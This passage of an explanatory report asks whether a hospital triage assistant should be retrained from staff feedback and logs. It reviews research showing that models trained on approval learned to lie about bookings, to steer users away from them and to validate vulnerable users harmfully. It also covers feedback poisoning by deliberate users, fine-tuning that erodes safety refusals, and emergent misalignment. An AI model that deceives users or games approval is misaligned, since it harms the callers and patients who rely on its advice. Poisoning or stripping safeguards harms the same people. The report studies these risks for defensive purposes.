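| Encouragement for everyone | 41.0% |
| Honest advice for the 98%, encouragement for the 2% | 80.2% |

An A/B test would show the last of these as a one-point improvement. Standard tests may also miss the problem. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained model scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

The obvious safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but raised the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

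These results came from simulated users and small models, though the harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Later evidence from real users is less direct. The GPT-4o update confirmed that training on approval can contribute to harmful validation in a commercial product. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. So a small, vulnerable group exists, and its members would hardly affect an average over all users, but this evidence doesn't show that ChatGPT had learned to identify them.

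On the triage line, the equivalent group might be nurses who are too busy to check the advice. If they handle 2% of calls, they handle ten a day. A model trained on acceptance could learn that nurses who type a hurried, five-word summary at 4 a.m. usually accept whatever it suggests. The harm would fall on callers, who don't rate the advice.

### Noise in follow-up messages

Written reactions contain more information than hearts or thumbs, but software has to find them first. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the feedback in about 100 real conversations by hand, then asked GPT-4o-mini to find it. The model found 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Current models would presumably do better.

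Even genuine praise can be a misleading sign that an answer was good. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. On inspection, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. Many of the weaker prompts that led to praise on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, were attempts to get past the model's safeguards. A developer who trained on praised answers would be training the model to answer requests it should refuse.

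This study also produced the mixed results of learning from complaints mentioned earlier. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for 20,000 WildChat conversations and trained Mistral 7B on them. In one version, GPT-4o-mini answered randomly chosen requests from scratch, and in another, it revised answers that users had disliked, taking their complaints into account. Compared with training on the answers written from scratch, training on the revisions gave a higher score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions (6.32 against 5.96), but a much lower score on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests (31.8 against 56.2). One explanation the researchers suggest is that Mistral learned to guess at unstated wishes, which made it worse at following instructions that were already clear.

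Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that feedback is useful and that the usual way of evaluating it is at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting a crucial detail, and asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback about the error. They also used real complaints from logged conversations. The share of problems fixed was:

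| Model revising the answer | Planted errors, without feedback → with feedback | Real complaints, without feedback → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% → 77.9% | 26% → 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% → 95.6% | 70% → 89% |

They then asked a stronger model which revision was better, using only the cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not. For the real complaints, it chose the corrected answer only 54% of the time when Qwen had written the revisions and 34% of the time when Gemini had. Further tests suggested that models are worse at recognising a correction they could not have made themselves. In a hospital, a nurse's most valuable edits are likely to be those that draw on something the model doesn't know, so a developer who used a language model to decide which edits to learn from might throw out the best ones.

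The experiment shows that correct feedback helps, but not that users' feedback is correct. The feedback on planted errors was correct by design. For the real complaints, an answer counted as fixed if it did what the user wanted, so a revision that followed a mistaken complaint would also count as fixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is only an approximation. They also discarded about half of the real feedback because it would not apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan.

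### Poisoning through feedback

The misleading reactions described so far were sincere, but people can also mislead a model on purpose. Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and users deliberately got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Some of those posts repeated what users had told Tay to say, so the episode is better evidence of how quickly people will attack a public chatbot than of what a model can learn from its users.

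*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides the stronger evidence. It showed that a single user with no special access could, just by writing prompts and voting on the answers, cause lasting changes in what a model told everyone, including invented facts, false financial news and less secure code. Training on preferences changed what the model presented as true, though developers sometimes think of such training as a matter of style.

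A hospital's assistant is better protected than a public chatbot because its users are employees with named accounts. The developer can limit how much any one account contributes to an update and hold back a change that rests on a few people's ratings. Those protections weaken if hospitals pool their logs, which they might have to do to collect enough data, because an intruder or a disgruntled employee at one site could then affect the advice at all of them. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops a mathematical method for certifying that online learning will withstand an attacker who adapts as the model changes. Its test on human feedback used a very simple reward model, so a developer could not yet rely on the method for a large language model.

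### Better signals, and which ones a hospital can collect

Advocates of learning from use can fairly reply that most of these failures come from weak signals, and that better ones exist. OpenAI's later work gives them some support. Thumbs-up ratings from people in crisis are unlikely to show how ChatGPT should respond to them, but in October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve responses to people in distress, and that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65–80%.

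The triage line's best signal is the diagnosis in the discharge letter, which shows whether the caller needed emergency care. Recovery is less informative. If 4% of calls are emergencies, about 96% of callers could still recover even if the assistant told everybody to rest. And if the dizzy woman recovers because the nurse overruled the assistant, a log that records only her recovery will count in favour of the bad advice. However, diagnoses arrive late, and some never arrive.

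Doctors can fill some of the gaps by reviewing calls without seeing what the assistant advised or whether the nurse approved. If they review ten random calls a day, they will see about 300 a month, of which only about 12 will be emergencies. They should also review every call in which the nurse changed the level of urgency, and every call from someone who reached the emergency department within three days of being told to stay at home. They still need the random calls, because errors that nobody noticed won't appear in the other two groups.

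The hospital can also make the nurses' reactions more informative with little effort. After an edit, the nurse could tap one of a few reasons on the screen, such as "heard something on the call", "local rule" or "wording". At 2:10, a single tap would have shown the developer that the typed summary lacked something the nurse could hear.

Nurses' approval is still useful if the developer keeps it from outweighing safety. To stop their model from saying goodbye just to get heart reactions, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two together. In the invented example of the honest and flattering answers, a minimum quality of 0.85 would exclude the flattering answer no matter how much weight approval had. On the triage line, the developer could use doctors' reviews and diagnoses to set that minimum, then use nurses' ratings to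 choose whichever of two safe answers is clearer and quicker to read.

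## Whether local adaptation improves fit

The hospital could also use diagnoses and doctors' reviews to adapt the assistant to its own callers. Local adaptation ranges from moving a threshold to retraining the weights. The aim is to improve fit, which is how well the assistant's outputs match the cases, rules and outcomes of the place where it is used.

A general model can fit a hospital badly because hospitals differ. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, a February 2026 paper, lists differences in patients, workflow, testing, and how staff write and code their records. For example, nurses at one hospital might type "no chest pain" whenever a caller denies it, while nurses at another mention chest pain only when the caller has it. A summary that doesn't mention chest pain then means different things at the two hospitals.

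Most measurements of local adaptation come from medicine, where researchers can check a model's predictions against diagnoses and deaths.

### How many local cases it takes

A general model's estimate is biased if the model learned from places where the true figure is different. An estimate from the hospital's own cases avoids that bias, but it is noisy when there are few cases. If the general estimate is off by *b*, its squared error is *b*², however many cases the hospital collects. If the true rate is *p* and the hospital uses the rate it observes in *n* labelled cases, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The local estimate is therefore better on average once

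*n* > *p*(1 − *p*) / *b*²

Suppose 20% of callers need to see a doctor the same day, and the general model assumes 24%. The local estimate becomes better after 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.04² = 100 labelled calls. Now suppose 1% of callers are having a heart attack, and the model assumes 0.6%. This time the hospital needs 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.004², or about 620. If doctors label ten random calls a day, collecting enough cases would take:

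| Condition | True rate | General model's rate | Labelled calls needed | Expected cases among them | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a doctor the same day | 20% | 24% | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Heart attack | 1% | 0.6% | 620 | 6 | 62 |
| Meningitis | 0.1% | 0.06% | 6,240 | 6 | 624 |

Rare dangerous conditions benefit last because the estimate depends on how many cases the sample contains, and most calls add none. After 100 labelled calls, the local figure for same-day visits is already as good as the general one, but there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the doctors have not seen a single heart attack. The local estimate for heart attacks would then be zero.

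This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every label is correct and that the hospital needs only one rate for each condition, whereas the risk of a heart attack varies with age, symptoms and medicines. Squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, although a missed heart attack is much worse than a needless trip.

The hospital can instead take a weighted average of the two estimates. If *v* is the expected squared error of the local estimate, the best weight for that estimate is *b*²/(*b*² + *v*). After 100 calls, the two estimates of same-day visits should get equal weight, and averaging them halves the expected squared error. The hospital won't know *b* exactly, but it can apply the same idea by starting from the general model and changing it only a little.

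### Predicting illness and death

*Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) compared three ways of moving a model to a new site. Its models, which predate hospitals' use of large language models, used blood tests and vital signs to predict which emergency patients had COVID-19. The researchers trained a model at each of four English hospital trusts (groups of hospitals) and tested it at the other three. They used each model unchanged, with a new threshold set on local patients, and with its weights fine-tuned on half of the local training data.

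They aimed for a sensitivity of 85%. They also measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average results were:

| Trust | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | Sensitivity, fine-tuned | AUROC, unchanged | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
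| Oxford | 75.7% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 0.866 | 0.873 |
| Portsmouth | 67.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Birmingham | 71.0% | 88.3% | 86.1% | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Bedfordshire | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.915 | 0.925 |

Moving the threshold provided most of the gain in sensitivity, though it can also cause more false alarms. It cannot change AUROC, because it doesn't change the order of the patients' scores. Fine-tuning improved the order only slightly. For the triage line, the equivalent of moving the threshold would be changing how much risk the assistant accepts before it recommends emergency care. Like the influenza figure in the change plan, that is a single number and easy to test.

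Yang and colleagues also trained models entirely on local data. These models had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned models at the three larger trusts. At Bedfordshire, which supplied only 1,177 patients, the fine-tuned models had the higher AUROC (0.925 against 0.902). We would expect this from the trade-off between bias and noise, but Bedfordshire's test set contained only 29 patients with COVID-19, so the difference could be chance.

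Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied adaptation over time as well as between sites. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained the model on admissions from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19.

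A detector compared the model's outputs from a recent 14-day window with its outputs on earlier patients. If the difference was statistically significant, the system retrained the model on recent cases. The detector did not require mortality data, so it could raise an alarm before the outcomes arrived. Retraining required the outcomes and worked best with the previous 60 days of data. Training on longer periods led to overfitting and catastrophic forgetting.

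Updates triggered by the detector worked better than updates at fixed intervals, and better than leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. Subasri and colleagues report that these updates raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with the unchanged model, which is implausibly large. The maximum AUROC is 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, whereas the original model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the main groups of diseases. It is believable that the updates helped, but a hospital shouldn't plan on a gain this large.

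Comparing the hospitals gave more modest results. A model trained on all seven raised AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. A model trained only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals. The triage line's developer might therefore do better to pool logs from similar hospitals than from every available hospital.

### Moving imaging models to new hospitals

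Medical imaging provides the clearest examples of a general model failing at a new site. Scanners and settings differ, so a model may receive images unlike any in its training data. *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses a language model to choose how to adapt an imaging model to a new hospital. The system keeps the original model unless the local evidence favours the adapted version.

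In ten of their tests, the imaging model had to outline an organ or other structure on a scan. The Dice score measures how well its outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 to 1. Gu and colleagues compared their system with a fixed recipe that always retrained the last layers of the model:

| Labelled images | Fixed recipe: average Dice | Fixed recipe: sites made worse | MedAdaptAgent: average Dice | MedAdaptAgent: sites made worse |
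|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.483 | – | 0.483 | – |
| 1 | 0.457 | 7 of 10 | 0.516 | 1 of 10 |
| 5 | 0.737 | 1 of 10 | 0.694 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 | 0.697 | 1 of 10 | 0.774 | 0 of 10 |

Retraining on a single image usually made the model worse, while retraining on 20 produced a large average gain. Most of that gain came from the five sites where the original model scored lowest, including one where it scored zero. Retraining on 20 labeled images raised the average score at those sites from 0.192 to 0.708. At the other five, where the original model already scored above 0.7, the average rose only from 0.775 to 0.840. The test images may also have been too easy, since slices from one patient could appear in both the training and the test sets.

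The gains were smaller on image classification tasks, such as grading eye disease. Average AUROC rose from 0.810 to 0.837, using 12 labels in most cases. Gu and colleagues then repeated the selection with different sets of labels, for a total of 52 decisions. Choosing whichever model scored highest on the local labels made performance worse in 13 of them. Requiring evidence of improvement over the original model reduced that number to 9 and the largest loss of AUROC from 0.343 to 0.184. A hospital that checked an update on a dozen calls would run a similar risk, which is why the change plan for the triage line sets aside 1,000 emergencies for testing.

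Training fewer parameters can help when data are scarce. In *QuPID*, Ahn, Roh and colleagues (2026) adapted a search tool that finds similar medical images, leaving the underlying image model fixed. On a public collection of chest X-rays, training 60 parameters raised the share of relevant images among the top five from 31.2% to 42.8%. This beat adapters with up to 5.25 million parameters, and its lead was widest when only 512 training images were available. A triage line could similarly tune the search through its notes before trying to retrain the model, though Ahn and colleagues did not test their method in a working hospital.

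No single method of adaptation is best for every imaging task. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies and found no consistent ranking between leaving the model fixed, training a small part of it and retraining all of it. Only 24.5% of the studies had confirmed validation on independent outside data, and 1.4% reported on calibration or uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often patients turn out to be ill, so that, for example, a tenth of the patients given a 10% risk are ill. The lack of reporting on this is a serious gap because a triage nurse needs that information to decide whether a patient should be seen tonight or tomorrow.

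### Adapting to one hospital after another

Privacy rules often stop hospitals from pooling their records. A developer might instead train the model at one hospital and then at the next, but the later training may undo some of the earlier training.

In *CARL-CXR*, Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026) kept the main model fixed and gave each site its own adapter. They trained on MIMIC-CXR (377,110 chest X-rays) and then on CheXpert (224,316 X-rays from a different population). After the second round, AUROC on MIMIC-CXR had fallen only from 0.752 to 0.740. It fell about six times as much with one older method of limiting forgetting and about eleven times as much with another.

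The system also had to choose an adapter for each X-ray based on which collection the image resembled. It chose correctly for 75% of images, whereas guessing between the two adapters would be right about half the time. The triage service can avoid this problem because the phone line a caller reaches identifies the hospital.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCL-Bench*, tested longer sequences with language models. Their models learned ten biomedical text tasks one after another, such as answering questions about research and recognising drug interactions. The researchers repeated the experiment with the tasks in eight different orders. For T5-base, a small model with 222 million weights, average accuracy across all ten tasks at the end was:

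| Training method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning on each task in turn | 28.5% |
| LoRA updates trained in turn (O-LoRA) | 42.1% |
| Mixing in stored examples from earlier tasks | 60.3% |
| Stored examples, plus a block on updates that would worsen them (GEM) | 70.9% |
| A separate adapter for each task | 72.5% |
| All ten tasks at once | 76.1% |

Using an adapter does not by itself prevent forgetting. O-LoRA trained few weights but still led to a lot of forgetting. Separate adapters worked well because training on a new task left the earlier adapters unchanged, and they retained the most performance on old tasks for the computing time used. Forgetting was worst when the task was to label an article with several overlapping topics, and milder on tasks with a few fixed answers.

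The figures probably exaggerate what would happen to a triage assistant, because two hospitals' calls have more in common than two of these tasks. The results also differed between models, so a developer has to repeat the comparison with its own. In a shorter test, plain fine-tuning left T5-base with 23% accuracy and Qwen-0.6B, which is nearly three times as large, with 41%. But separate adapters reached 68% with T5-base and only 60% with Qwen-0.6B.

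### Language models in clinics

The best field evidence about a locally configured language model comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician to warn of a possible error. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics.

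Penda used OpenAI's GPT-4o without changing its weights. Staff wrote a prompt that described the clinics, summarised the relevant guidelines and gave examples of each colour of alert. They adjusted the alert thresholds and chose when the software should consult the model. After clinicians complained, staff also stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics couldn't perform.

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. Independent doctors, who did not know which clinicians had it, then rated 5,666 of the visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, and OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Still, the random assignment makes this good evidence that the tool helped.

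The Penda study is weak evidence that the local adjustments helped, because the comparison group had no AI tool. The gain could have come from GPT-4o's general medical knowledge. Comparing the study's two periods doesn't isolate the effect of the adjustments either. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in the first month, a change too small to distinguish from chance. By the main period, Penda had revised the prompt and thresholds, but it had also made the tool faster, coached clinicians and shown them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Measuring the effect of the local adjustments would have required a third group using the same model with a generic prompt.

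A later trial of AI Consult, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu et al., 2026), has the same limitation. It enrolled 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinicians at 16 clinics. According to ReachMD, the comparison group used the same record system with the tool switched off. The tool again improved clinicians' decisions, but ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

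The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, so better decisions may still have helped some patients. Detecting one would take more than 100,000 patients, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. The triage line would need 200 days to take that many calls, and the hospital would have to learn the outcome of every one. A trial comparing a tuned assistant with an untuned one might need even more patients, because tuning is likely to make less difference than having a tool at all.

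Other studies compare specialised language models with general ones. OpenEvidence, a medical search company, and its academic partners found some years ago that relatively small clinical models could substantially outperform larger ones trained on general text. Carey's *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?* describes a 2025 study in which a model fine-tuned to summarise radiology findings did better than GPT-4o. General models have improved a lot since then. *Fine-tuning a clinical AI model to frontier parity* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Heidi Health's own small model matched a leading one in blind comparisons of answers to clinical questions. Kelly is the company's chief executive. Because the claim is parity, the advantage would be in size and cost more than quality. All three cases show the value of training for a task, which is different from training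 for a site. Cursor's A/B results don't show the value of training for a site either, because they came from one model shared by all its users.

Local adaptation has a well-established benefit for narrow predictions whose outcomes a hospital can check, especially when the hospital only has to reset a threshold, and for imaging models that fail on a new site's scans. An assistant very likely also works better when its prompt says which tests a clinic can perform, though the Penda studies did not measure that effect separately. There is little evidence that retraining a language model on one hospital's calls helps, and the least evidence is for rare emergencies. A hospital considering retraining should first compare the assistant with the best current general model, using a good local prompt for both.

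### What better local fit can cost

Adapting to local practice can mean copying local bad habits. In early tests, AI Consult often raised red alerts because a clinician had left out part of the patient's history. Korom and colleagues accept that it was reasonable to request the missing information, but Penda relaxed the threshold because clinicians would have had to change how they kept notes too much. This was probably sensible, since clinicians start to ignore a tool that interrupts them constantly, but it also meant accepting less complete histories.

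At Penda, people made that compromise deliberately. If a developer trains the weights on nurses' edits, the assistant can learn the nurses' habits without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose nurses at a hospital with a crowded emergency department tend to tell older callers with hip pain to wait until morning. The trained assistant's advice would match the nurses' advice more often, but more people with broken hips would spend the night at home. Training on patient outcomes would reduce this risk, though treatment can distort outcomes too.

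Local adaptation can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its decision rules as readable code, an approach close to learning through notes. They simulated a hospital changing how it assesses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system learned rules from 1,000 patients under the old method, then revised them using 40 patients under the new one. Compared with rules written from scratch for the same 40 patients, the revised rules correctly identified more of the positive cases (sensitivity of 89.1% against 81.2%) but fewer of the negative ones (specificity of 28.7% against 37.0%). Accuracy was almost the same, at 58.9% against 59.1%.

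The revised rules mainly raised alarms more readily. If the triage assistant changed by the same amounts, it would catch about 1.6 more of the 20 emergencies each day and send about 40 more of the other 480 callers to hospital needlessly. That might be worth it if the extra emergencies were heart attacks, but the hospital couldn't judge that from a single accuracy score.

Local adaptation can improve average fit while worsening it for small groups. Suppose 95% of a hospital's callers belong to a group in which 20% need emergency care after a fall, and the other 5% belong to a frailer group in which 40% do. A general model assumes 24% for everyone, and the hospital replaces this with its own overall rate, 21%. The error shrinks from four percentage points to one for the larger group but grows from 16 points to 19 for the frailer group. The average squared error still falls by about a third.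 In a related result, Subasri and colleagues found that giving their model patients' diagnosis codes improved overall performance but widened the gaps between groups of diseases. Separate estimates for each group would help, but a reliable estimate for the smaller group would take much longer because it has fewer cases.

Finally, a model that fits one hospital better may do worse at others. *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* (2022) reports that models built for one health system lost up to 4.1% of their AUROC when researchers applied them elsewhere. In Toronto, fine-tuning on more and more data from community hospitals steadily worsened predictions at academic ones. If each hospital has its own adapter, one hospital's training can't degrade another's assistant. But when a hospital takes a neighbour's overflow calls at night, the software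 has to switch to the neighbour's adapter and local notes, or callers will get advice fitted to the wrong hospital.

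## Whether updating wears away safety training

Retraining an assistant on a hospital's calls can also undo some of its safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, take care where a mistake could hurt someone, and be honest about what it doesn't know. Retraining can weaken these behaviors like any others the model has learned, even if the calls contain nothing harmful.

Suppose a father calls to ask how much of an adult sleeping pill would keep his toddler quiet, and an inexperienced nurse types the question into the assistant. The assistant should decline to give a dose and suggest that the nurse ask what is wrong with the child. Such calls are so rare that a month's log of 15,000 calls may contain none. If retraining on a log with no such calls makes the assistant more willing to give a dose, its error on that log stays the same, so nothing in the training corrects the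 change.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals directly. Suppose a model answers a request with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and otherwise refuses. The score *s* is the model's general tendency to answer, *w*, minus 6 if the request looks dangerous. With *w* = 3, the model answers 95% of ordinary requests and 5% of dangerous ones. The model answered nearly every request in the log, so training on the log raises *w*, say to 5. The model now answers 99% of ordinary requests and 27% of dangerous ones. It still detects dangerous requests equally well and subtracts 6 from their score, but that score is now −1 instead of −3.

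The first clear evidence of this came from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary requests and answers, going through the data once. Then they gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share with the worst rating was:

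| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Some safeguards, such as those against malware and fraud, weakened more than most. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally made the damage worse. That is a concern for a hospital that wants to update its assistant quickly from a few hundred calls.

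Newer models have the same weakness. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three of them in four successive stages: general requests, maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose from 2.1% before this training to an average of 36.7% over the four stages for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 3.2% to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are small models, so a hospital should measure the loss of safety in its own model before relying on such figures.

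A single safety score may not be enough to detect whether updating wears away safety training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that trained two models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The models changed mainly in particular tendencies, which an overall score would have missed.

### Which examples do the damage

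Bach and colleagues also asked which training examples were responsible. They calculated each example's gradient, whose size measures how strongly the example pushes on the weights. For a single word, the push on that word's score is one minus the probability the model already gave it. If the assistant gave "tonight" a probability of 0.3, the push from a nurse's correction to "tonight" is 0.7, compared with 0.05 for a word the assistant already gave a probability of 0.95.

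In a separate experiment, they trained each model on 3,000 of Dolly's 15,000 examples, chosen in three different ways. The attack success rates were:

| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Their explanation is that safety training is a small correction made after training on a huge amount of general text, and a model tends to revert to what it learned first. On this account, the examples that differ most from what the safety-trained model would say cause the most reversion. The models trained on examples with large gradients did end up closer to their versions from before safety training. But individual gradients pointed only weakly in that direction, so the explanation is tentative.

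The examples with large gradients were mostly short, and their content was not especially harmful. Their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with moderate gradients. A chat model that usually writes paragraphs assigns a very low probability to a one-word answer, so training on one produces a large gradient.

Choosing the smallest gradients instead of moderate ones protected safety further but reduced task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. Over the four-stage training, this choice lowered attack success from 10.2% to 8.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 18.3% to 13.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 6.0% to 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. A safety-critical service should usually accept the loss in performance for the added safety.

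But this method poses a particular problem for the triage line. "Emergency department tonight" is short and contradicts what the assistant expected, so the filter would probably discard it and keep the calls the assistant could learn nothing from. The hospital could exempt doctor-approved corrections from the filter. The developer would also have to pay for about 51% more computing.

### Replaying safety examples

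*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safety as ordinary catastrophic forgetting and tries the standard remedies. In its threat model, a company safety-trains a model and then lets customers upload data for further training, some of which may be harmful. The company controls the training method but not the data customers upload.

The team gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that merely looked harmful. Then they trained it on harmless data, either 5,000 maths problems or 10,000 programming tasks, using six methods from research on continual learning:

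| Method | Attack success after maths | Maths score | Attack success after programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% |
| EWC: penalise changes to weights that matter for safety | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% |
| MagMax: merge the safety and task weights afterwards | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% |
| LwF: keep the network's internal activity close to the old model's | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% |
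| A-GEM: adjust updates that would worsen stored safety examples | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| DER: replay safety examples with the old model's scores | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| Refresh: replay safety examples, with a brief unlearning step | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% |

The three methods that kept safety examples did best. DER (dark experience replay) stores each harmful request *x* together with *z*, the raw scores that the safety-trained model gave to every possible next token. It then minimises

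*L* = *L*(new) + λ E‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖²

where *f*(*x*) stands for the current model's scores. The stored scores contain more information than the text of a refusal, because they also record which other answers the old model nearly gave.

Replay also needed few stored examples. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, DER held attack success to 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50, compared with 76.7% for plain fine-tuning. This resistance to harmful data matters if someone tampers with the log. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten harmful examples, equivalent to 2% of the triage line's daily calls.

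But models trained with replay also refused more harmless requests. On harmless questions written to look dangerous, the plainly trained model refused 1.3% and the DER model 14.4%. Triage nurses ask such questions all the time, for instance how many paracetamol tablets would poison a child who has just swallowed some, so an assistant that refused one in seven of them would be dangerous. LwF refused only 3.0%, but when the harmful share of the data rose from 10% to 20%, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 2.7% to 55.6%.

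Qi and colleagues had much less success with replay. Adding 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers only from 31.8% to about 20%. One likely reason is that the model had learned safety through OpenAI's training with human feedback, while the added examples came from someone else's dataset. Alssum and colleagues replayed examples from the same data that had made their model safe. A hospital that rents a model usually doesn't have the model's original safety data, so the developer is better placed to use replay.

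### Distance penalties and adapters

A developer without any safety examples can instead penalise the new model for moving away from the old one. The usual penalty adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs:

*L* = *L*(new) + β KL(π(new) ‖ π(old))

This protected safety poorly in the experiments by Bach and colleagues. Average attack success fell from 36.7% to 33.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, and rose slightly for Qwen3-4B. A penalty measured on ordinary calls may not detect a change in how the model handles unusual ones. It would also hinder changes a hospital wants, such as a new rule for head injuries. LwF, which penalises distance inside the network, did much better in *Unforgotten Safety*, so it matters what the penalty measures.

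Training only an adapter is not enough to protect the safety training either. Alssum and colleagues used LoRA adapters throughout, including in the plain fine-tuning after which 66.0% of attacks succeeded. An adapter may be the worse choice in some cases. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that took on a malicious persona when researchers trained an adapter on insecure code, but not when they trained all its weights on the same data. The hospital can still remove an adapter, but only after somebody notices the problem.

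### Emergent misalignment

Besides losing old habits, a model can pick up new bad ones that go well beyond its training data. In a 2025 experiment, Betley's team trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment.

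Forgetting alone doesn't explain the effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) points out that it didn't appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. One explanation is that the model learns what kind of character would give such answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) identified the pattern of activity inside OpenAI's models that most strongly controlled the behaviour, and labelled it a toxic persona.

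Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree. They found that the trained model behaved worse on test questions that were closer to the training data in the original model's representations, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. They found no general direction of misalignment that transferred between models. If they are right, a hospital has little more reason for comfort, because bad examples from triage would do the most damage on questions that resemble triage, where people rely on the assistant.

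### Whether ordinary logs could cause it

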